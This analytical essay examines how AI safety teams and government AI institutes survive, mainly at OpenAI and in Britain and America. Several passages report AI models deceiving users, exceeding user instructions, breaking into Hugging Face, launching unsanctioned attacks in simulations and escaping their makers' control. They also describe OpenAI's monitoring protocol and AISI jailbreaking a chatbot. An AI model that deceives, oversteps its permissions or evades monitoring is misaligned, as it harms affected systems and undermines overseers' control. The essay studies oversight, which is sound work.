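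He argues that politicians usually need only a few agencies to work well, and that many citizens have given up expecting anything from the state. Senior officials elsewhere often owe their posts to connections, so promotion on merit would threaten them. People who leave a pocket can usually find something better than a job in an ordinary ministry, and a new government may distrust them because of their links to the old one.

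Roll also raises the most serious objection to pockets, that they drain talent from the rest of the state. Most of their staff come from other ministries, and the most committed officials tend to be the ones who move. The pockets' higher pay can make those left behind resentful and less willing to cooperate. The objection is plausible, but Roll infers this from how pockets recruit and doesn't measure what happened to the ministries that lost people.

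Ghana's commercial courts show that copying can work, at least in part. The first one, in Accra, did so well that businesses elsewhere asked for their own, and by 2016 six other regions had them. These courts resolved between 39 and 63 per cent of their cases, against an average of 28 per cent for all the High Courts, though the figures vary widely from year to year. The judiciary also spread the Accra court's practice of mediation to 67 courts. One of them settled 71 per cent of its 80 mediated cases, while another settled only 7 per cent of its 85. The second court used the same procedure but evidently lacked the skill or enthusiasm that made it work in Accra.

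In Brazil, trained people spread further than rules did. When politicians turned against DASP, its founder, Luis Simões Lopes, and many colleagues moved to a new foundation outside the government, the Fundação Getulio Vargas. Its schools taught administration, and its people staffed successive reforms. BNDE recruited many of its early staff from DASP through the foundation, then trained officials and company managers itself. Tasso Jereissati, a later student at the foundation, became governor of the poor state of Ceará, where child vaccination coverage rose from 25 to 90 per cent within a few years.

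This suggests an answer to the talent-drain objection. A pocket takes good people from its neighbours at first, but it can return more than it took if it trains others and has somewhere to send them. In Brazil this took decades and required a school that the government at the time did not control. McDonnell offers the link between the foundation and Brazil's later administrative strength only as a hypothesis.

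Central banking has spread further than any of these. *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), by the political scientist Juliet Johnson, draws on more than 160 interviews in 17 countries to describe how central banks changed after communism. Under communism they had mainly supplied money to state firms according to the plan. From around 1990, Western central banks and the International Monetary Fund ran courses for their staff, invited them to meetings and sent advisers. The staff learned to forecast inflation and set interest rates, and came to share the belief that a central bank should be independent and keep prices stable.

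Several conditions made this easier than most attempts to copy an agency. Central bankers everywhere do similar work, already agreed on its purpose, and weren't competing with one another. Their community was far older and richer than the network that government AI institutes formed in 2024. The task probably helped too, since ESID, the research centre behind Hickey's project, found that pockets are better at controlling inflation than at improving everyday public services.

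But Johnson found that the new central bankers often became closer to their foreign colleagues than to politicians and voters at home. Many governments had accepted independent central banks to please lenders or to join the European Union, without being convinced of the case for them. After the financial crisis of 2008, some governments began to take back control of their central banks. In 2013 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, made his own economy minister governor of the central bank. Foreign central banks had helped train the Hungarian bank's staff but had no say in who led it.

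## How have safety teams inside AI companies fared?

Safety teams in AI companies have much shorter histories than central banks. OpenAI's are the best documented, because the company has set up and reorganised so many of them. In the teams' names, "alignment" means making AI systems do what their makers intend, and "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

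| Team | Size | Resources promised | Leaders | Lifespan | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Unpublished (about 30 people worked on AGI safety across OpenAI) | A fifth of OpenAI's computing power | Both left in May 2024 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Unpublished | None known | Miles Brundage left in October 2024 | Until October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams |
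| Mission Alignment | 7 | None known | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left by August 2026 | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Unpublished | None known | Three heads moved to other jobs, in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | From late 2023 (OpenAI denies that it ended in July 2026) | Separate leaders for each type of risk |

### What happened to OpenAI's teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, but it lasted ten months. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. How much OpenAI owed the team is open to some argument, because it had promised a fifth of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Divided evenly,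 that would still have come to 5 per cent a year.

The team also lost its patron early. Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, was a co-founder of OpenAI and a member of its board. In November 2023 he and other directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he was back within days. Sutskever changed his mind about the dismissal but never returned to the office, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the AI industry. He formally left in May 2024, as did the team's other leader, Jan Leike. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

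Superalignment therefore lasted about six months after its patron, Sutskever, lost influence, which fits the research on agencies whose protectors fall from power. But if the shortage of computing power began before November 2023, his loss of influence cannot explain it.

Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's executives on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. When he resigned, he wrote that neither was ready and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI moved his economists under its new chief economist and spread the others among several teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Achiam, whose Mission Alignment team Altman had announced a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Some of Brundage's projects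 may continue at OpenAI, but they have been through two reorganisations and lost two leaders.

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and planned how to contain them. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had already divided the work among several teams, with an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, but he held the job for about five months. The three heads lasted about seven months on average.

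In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving after two years and that Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily. Chen told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left the company in July.

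The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, soon after the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added this denial to its own story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

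Nobody disputes that different senior people now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these leaders, and another who covers AI systems that could improve themselves, all report to Jain, so the disagreement is mostly over whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team. OpenAI's statement did not name a head of Preparedness, and Scandinaro has moved to a narrower job on self-improving AI.

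### Did the work outlive the teams?

OpenAI made two decisions in the following weeks that suggest it did. The first depended on its Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber capability. A model at that level could attack well-defended computer systems without a person telling it how. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to this and to the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run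 on hold for longer.

OpenAI also started monitoring many more of its own experiments. Software now looks for signs of unauthorised access or data theft while a model is working. If it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default, and safety specialists don't have to persuade researchers to do it.

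The second decision came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

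These decisions are fairly good evidence that somebody at OpenAI could still stop a model after the July reorganisation. The reorganisation may still have done harm, since the old team might have acted sooner or insisted on more. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in, and a safety team can win an argument more easily when politicians and journalists are asking the same questions.

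The two cases also differ in how much the company had to give up. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had expected this version to be especially good at working without human help, and such faults would annoy customers who used it that way. Cancelling a model that customers loved but that could also help a terrorist would be a harder test.

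The August decision was closer to that test, because OpenAI was worried about something Astra could do well. But it only delayed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Later that month AISI reported that in simulations this model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had stated were real. So the function survived at OpenAI but still let through a model with serious faults.

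### One safety team, or safety staff in every team?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the July changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for this. A central team often learns about a model only after others have decided how to build it, and its reports can go unread. A cyber specialist who sits with the engineers can see a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Next Web points out that many computer security departments have made the same change and called it an improvement.

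The case for a single team is that some dangers are visible only to someone who sees all the results. Suppose one specialist assesses a model's hacking skills and approves it because, although it can hack, it will do so only on request. Another assesses its honesty and approves it because, although it sometimes deceives people, it couldn't do much damage. Each judgement sounds sensible alone, but each depends on an assumption that the other specialist's results contradict.

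A single team also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. If a release goes wrong, a regulator can ask the team's head what they recommended. Having one team keeps committed people together too, which McDonnell's argument about thresholds supports. This matters especially if a product's manager would otherwise decide their promotions and bonuses.

A safety specialist prevents harm only by noticing a problem and getting someone to act on it.

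| Arrangement | Problems noticed | Warnings acted on | Problems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in product teams, with little authority | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| One central team that can hold up a release | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Staff in product teams, who report to a central head with that power | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Embedded specialists are better at noticing problems, and a central team is better at getting action. The third arrangement combines the two, and OpenAI could fairly say it now has something similar, since its specialists report to Jain. But the figures for that arrangement rest on the assumptions that Jain can hold up a release and that specialists who work beside the engineers will still tell her what they find. The September decision supports the first assumption, but the second is hard to check from outside.

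The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It announced the August pause itself, but the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed later that day. But this mostly tests how open the company is. To find out who has authority, we would need to know how often safety staff recommended a delay, how often management agreed, and whether one person put all the results together before each release. It would also help to know how long the tests took. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, and the company replied that its practices were still "really rigorous".

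### What gives a safety team leverage?

A team has most leverage if the company can't release a model without its agreement, because executives then have to consult it. Preparedness had some of this power through its tests. Mission Alignment had little, since its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, and a launch could go ahead without it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". If so, OpenAI's control over releases depended heavily on him, and the company moved him to other work.

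Safety teams also gain leverage by improving the product. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of their answers, which later made ChatGPT far more useful. Monitoring became similarly valuable in 2026, because OpenAI could not safely run its own experiments without it. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI was reportedly much less generous with computing power for Superalignment, whose results might not have been useful for years.

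This resembles the position of Uganda's central bank, which got its way in 2016 because its advice suited the president. It has the same weakness. Executives will readily fund a team that makes models more reliable, but the team may have little time for dangers that don't yet affect customers. A company could truthfully say that it spends more on safety every year, even while it spends less on the risks that worried its founders.

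The third source of leverage is that able researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in their letter of November 2023 by threatening to leave together, but they did so to bring back the chief executive rather than to protect a safety team. Safety researchers mostly left one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

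People who have left can no longer threaten to leave. Their departure also weakens those who stay, since fewer remain to complain. Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When the members who care most about an organisation's quality can leave easily, it loses the people most likely to make it improve.

Employees who leave can still put pressure on a company by explaining why. But for years, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifetime promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then abandoned it.

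In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, thought the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

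OpenAI has given few details, so it is hard to judge who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from people with good motives. But outside contacts are one of the main ways specialists keep their standards when their employer wants something else. The three researchers also said colleagues had become more afraid to speak openly. If that is true, OpenAI's other safety staff may have lost some leverage even if the dismissals were justified.

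### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AI companies had already broken up several teams that worked on ethical issues such as bias and privacy. Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru left in 2020, and she said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in 2022 and closed it in March 2023, though it kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products. Microsoft and Meta, like OpenAI later, said the work would continue elsewhere.

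Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has been more stable. It has had a group working on the safety of advanced AI since about 2016, with a natural patron in Shane Legg, a co-founder who was worried about the problem before the company existed. In April 2025 the group published a 145-page account of how it hoped to prevent the misuse and misalignment of AGI. The research on agencies would lead us to expect roughly this kind of team to last, because it has a steady patron, a large and profitable host, and time to build up its methods.

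But a safety team can last without having influence. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, though many people then considered it the most capable model available. Obsolete noted that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google published a short report a few weeks after the release. Its safety researchers may have done all their tests on time, but nobody outside the company could check this when the model came out.

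Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provide less evidence about enclaves because neither is known for a large or long-lived team working on catastrophic risks. In 2025 internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks in its products. In 2026 a Meta model was among those that attacked outside systems during tests. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and xAI published one the next month. By February 2026 nearly half of xAI's founding team had left, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), though people leave start-ups for many reasons.

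The comparison suggests that safety work can be weak even at a company that has never dissolved a safety team, because the company may never have set one up. OpenAI has had more reorganisations than the others partly because it had more teams to reorganise.

### Leaving to start another company

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. The Obsolete Newsletter repeats a report, which Anthropic disputes, that they had first tried to push Altman out over safety concerns. At their own company, they could set the priorities themselves instead of defending a safety group inside a company with other priorities.

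This solves the problem of the patron, at least at first, because the chief executive is among those who wanted the safety work. It also helps safety staff elsewhere, since a threat to resign is more believable when a good job is waiting. Leike went to Anthropic after Superalignment closed. So did John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led its alignment work, though he left within about six months. Scandinaro moved the other way when he took over Preparedness.

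OpenAI lost people because of this. The Obsolete Newsletter looked at four AI policy papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company by October 2024. Five years is a long time in a young industry, and the authors left for various reasons. But if the Anthropic founders had stayed, OpenAI would have had several more senior people who cared about safety when its board and chief executive fell out in 2023. It is impossible to know whether they could have changed the outcome.

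Anthropic also has to make money, so it has much the same reasons as any other company to release models quickly. By August 2026 its annualised revenue was about $47 billion, compared with about $40 billion at OpenAI, according to CTech, citing the *Financial Times*. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 (Future Humanism, 2026). In his resignation letter, he wrote that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". One letter is weak evidence about a whole company, and Sharma said he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society. Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests, so founding a company to work on safety evidently doesn't prevent such failures.

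Starting a rival also has a downside for everyone. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its users could threaten to go to Anthropic, which makes the next delay harder to justify. Founders can plausibly argue that somebody would have competed with OpenAI anyway, so it is better for the competitor to care about safety. But any founder can say this, and the argument works only if the new company behaves better than the one it displaces.

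Some people who left have avoided this problem by not selling a product. Brundage moved into non-profit policy work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build nothing else until it has a safe and extremely capable AI. Both men gave up some influence for independence. Brundage can now publish without OpenAI's permission, but he is no longer there when it decides whether to release a model.

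### Do safety teams mainly protect the company's reputation?

Some critics think that safety teams do more for their employers' reputations than for safety. A well-known team reassures customers, attracts idealistic recruits and lets the company tell politicians that it has the risks under control. Superalignment is probably the best example. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised it a striking amount of computing power, which by most accounts it did not provide. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory. If legislators believe that companies already restrain themselves, a safety team could even make the public less safe by delaying laws that would do more.

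Jackson reports a similar suspicion that OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to make its technology seem more powerful. He doesn't find this convincing, because investors appear to have reacted badly to news of dangerous models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had good reason to care how investors reacted.

Sacrifices like these are the best reply to the objection. A company that wanted only a good name would fund a safety team and its publications but keep the team out of release decisions. It would not stop training its latest models for two weeks or cancel a launch just before its main annual event. OpenAI may still have done these things partly to look responsible after the Hugging Face break-in. But concern for reputation does some good if it leads a company to hold back a dangerous model.

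Public promises also give critics a standard to judge companies by. We know that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team too little computing power only because it had said how much the team would get. Similarly, we know that Google's report was late only because Google had committed to publishing it sooner. A company with no safety team and no commitments would not have faced either criticism.

This reply works much better for teams that can delay a release, because they change what the company does even if they also improve its image. A team that only writes papers or speaks for the company's mission may be useful, but it is much harder to show that the company would behave worse without it. Jackson credits OpenAI for its decision but still calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to decide which models are safe enough to release, because its competitors may be less careful.

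The objection makes it hard for a researcher to decide whether to join such a team. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that a public resignation puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other people who care about safety from taking the job. That does little harm if the company's leaders will never listen, but if they might, it could leave the company without anyone who would have spoken up. Brundage seems to have seen both sides. He resigned because he thought he could do more outside, but in his farewell message he told his colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared deeply about its mission, and that they had an obligation to say so when they thought it was making a mistake.

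## Why has Britain's AI institute fared better than America's?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. Both have outlasted the governments that founded them, and both have dropped "safety" from their names. But Britain's institute now has £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff, while the American one has about $10 million a year and no permanent director. The American institute has also stopped publishing its findings.

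Two cases can't settle why some AI safety groups do better than others. But the British and American institutes make a more useful comparison than most pairs, because they began at the same time with much the same task, in governments that both wanted their AI industries to grow.

### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in spring 2023 with £100 million. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and later recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early, became the taskforce's chair and sold his stake in the company to avoid a conflict of interest. The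 sale cost him a great deal, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. In November 2023 Sunak announced at a summit at Bletchley Park that the taskforce would become an institute.

The AI Security Institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government". Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is far more than most British civil servants earn, though some of the institute's staff turned down millions at AI companies to work there. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Companies let its testers examine models before release, and by May 2026 the testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. One team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers report such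 problems to the companies, which try to fix them.

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept the institute. His technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. That August, Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser, and she did both jobs. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that his replacement was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

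AISI did its best-known work under Beaumont. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

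Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and broke up the science department. AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's 24 July press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In August, Henry de Zoete became the institute's third director and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and had helped set up the institute.

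Britain's institute has changed directors twice in about three years, which would look alarming in a central bank by the standard of Cukierman and colleagues. But neither departing director seems to have left over a disagreement with ministers. Ilott moved to a more senior job, and Beaumont was only an interim. Hogarth has stayed on as chair, and Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning.

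AISI also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, in 2026. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation, and would keep advising the institute. He had joined from Google DeepMind expecting mainly to advise on policy, because he thought most useful technical safety research needed a company's models and computers. He now thinks he was wrong about this, partly because company safety teams tend to pursue the same narrow range of strategies.

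Irving also thought the institute had less friction with the rest of government than when he joined. In his experience, officials who see a group use its freedom to get results tend to give it more freedom. He was trying to recruit a successor when he wrote this, so he had a reason to describe the place favourably. But the institute's history fits his account. Burnham brought AISI closer to his own office when he could have left it in an ordinary ministry.

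### America's institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Under President Joe Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, which left the institute's future in doubt. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month, and other staff have left since.

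The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the change shifted the institute's emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

In April 2026 the US government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. An official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still doing the job alongside his own.

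The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although it is one of the companies whose models the centre tests. A company may prefer one competent federal tester to many different demands from states and customers.

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously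 to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### The bill to put the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has been trying to establish the centre in law since 2024. The House science committee approved a bill that year, but it did not become law. Shortly after Trump took office, Obernolte promised to try again (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

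His first attempt, in June 2026, was a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that it would give the centre $300 million over three years and have it license private auditors to check large AI developers. But the draft was immediately controversial because it would also block state AI laws for three years. In July the two members introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

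Obernolte's other attempt was a much narrower bill, H.R. 9363, which deals only with the centre. He introduced it on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties, and the science committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the centre at NIST under its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test models under voluntary agreements with companies and would have no power to regulate.

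The bill would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire on special pay.

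A statute like this would make the centre harder to close, but it would have prevented very little of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the April firing would still have been legal. The director "may" publish the centre's evaluations but would not have to. The director could also send assessments straight to the president's National Security Council, which would formalise closer ties with the White House. The whole section would expire after five years.

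Central bank laws, including Turkey's before 2018, are much stronger on these points.

One clause would keep information that a company gives the director confidential and bar any government from using it to regulate the company. This could help the centre do its work, because companies would have less to fear from voluntary tests. But if a test found something dangerous, the director might need the company's consent to tell the public.

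In early August, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action still listed the June committee vote as the bill's latest action. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again. Democrats take over the majority that month (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The change of majority may not hurt the centre's chances much, since Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, included a federal role in testing in the principles for AI law she published in October (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

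### The two institutes in late 2026

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute (AISI) | CAISSI, formerly CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute |
| Host | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $10 million |
| Pay ceiling for most staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | A little under $200,000 |
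| Directors since 2023 | Three | At least four, including the acting one |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Published findings | Frequent, though much of its research stays private | Stopped by August 2026 |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Statute of its own | Apparently none | None |

"Fared better" here means that AISI has kept its staff, money and influence. It is harder to know how much safer AISI has made anyone. Its staff can find faults in a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. It is also unclear how much they know about how companies build their models. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

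### Money and pay

Money is the most obvious difference. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI could employ 40 but would have nothing left for computers, while AISI could employ 100 for less than a third of its budget.

But the American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so the United States could easily afford an institute as large as AISI. The small budget mostly shows that the government did not much want a large institute. Money also can't explain the decline since 2024. Congress set aside about $10 million that year too, when the institute had a permanent director, was publishing, and was testing new models jointly with AISI.

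Pay rules explain less of the difference than they seem to. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $197,000, almost exactly AISI's ceiling at current exchange rates. That pay is more generous by British standards, and an American specialist gives up more money by turning down a company job. But AISI has also recruited Americans who could have had technology jobs in San Francisco. Xander Davies, who leads the team that broke OpenAI's safeguards, came to London after studying at Harvard.

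Good colleagues may attract people as much as pay does, here as in Ghana. AISI spent its first money on specialists, who then attracted others. Fifteen well-paid experts at CAISI might do the same, but only if the government gave them a director who stayed and work they could show to others.

### Party and president

Biden's government founded the American institute, and Trump's team may have seen it as part of a policy they had promised to abolish. This probably explains much of what happened in 2025, including the institute's first name change. Britain's institute, founded under Sunak, also passed to a rival party, but Labour had never campaigned against it. Two years later, a Labour government made Sunak's former adviser the institute's director.

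This explanation is much weaker for 2026. Trump's own administration had hired the director it fired in April, and it also appointed Fall. By then Trump's officials had chosen the centre's name and mission. Republicans in Congress wrote the bill to put the centre into law and voted for it unanimously in committee. An institute that both parties support in Congress can still do badly if the president and his officials neglect it.

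The difference between the two political systems makes this more likely in the United States. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can create an institute, fund it and move it within months, as Sunak and Burnham did. An American president shares control of the budget with Congress, so a supporter in either branch can achieve less alone. If the hypothesis about vetoes in Leonard's survey is right, an American statute might eventually protect CAISSI better than anything AISI has, but CAISSI has not had that protection so far.

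### Who needs the findings?

Britain has more reason than the United States to want a testing institute. Most of the leading models come from American companies, and British ministers cannot count on those companies to disclose problems. AISI gives the prime minister an independent source of advice. Its access to Mythos also gave Britain early knowledge that other governments lacked.

AISI's warnings also cost Britain little. If they delayed an American model, most of the lost income would be American. British governments want investment from the same companies, so the warnings still have some cost for Britain, but much less than they would for the United States. This seems to give AISI a weaker version of the protection that revenue authorities get from bringing in income.

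An American president faces a harder choice, because an unfavourable report from a federal tester could hurt an American company, and Trump wants American companies to lead the world in AI. But his interest in testing has grown. In May 2026 his administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, somewhat similar to Britain's approach. It settled for an executive order that asks companies to volunteer new models for review. After AI agents escaped their makers' control that summer, he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check that they do it.

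Fear made Uganda's president listen to his central bank again, but the incidents of 2026 did not rescue CAISSI. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. He evidently wanted advice on AI but went elsewhere for much of it. CAISSI had a tiny budget and no permanent head at the time, so it was badly placed to help. This is Irving's observation in reverse, since an institute that officials neglect produces fewer results, which gives them less reason to stop neglecting it.

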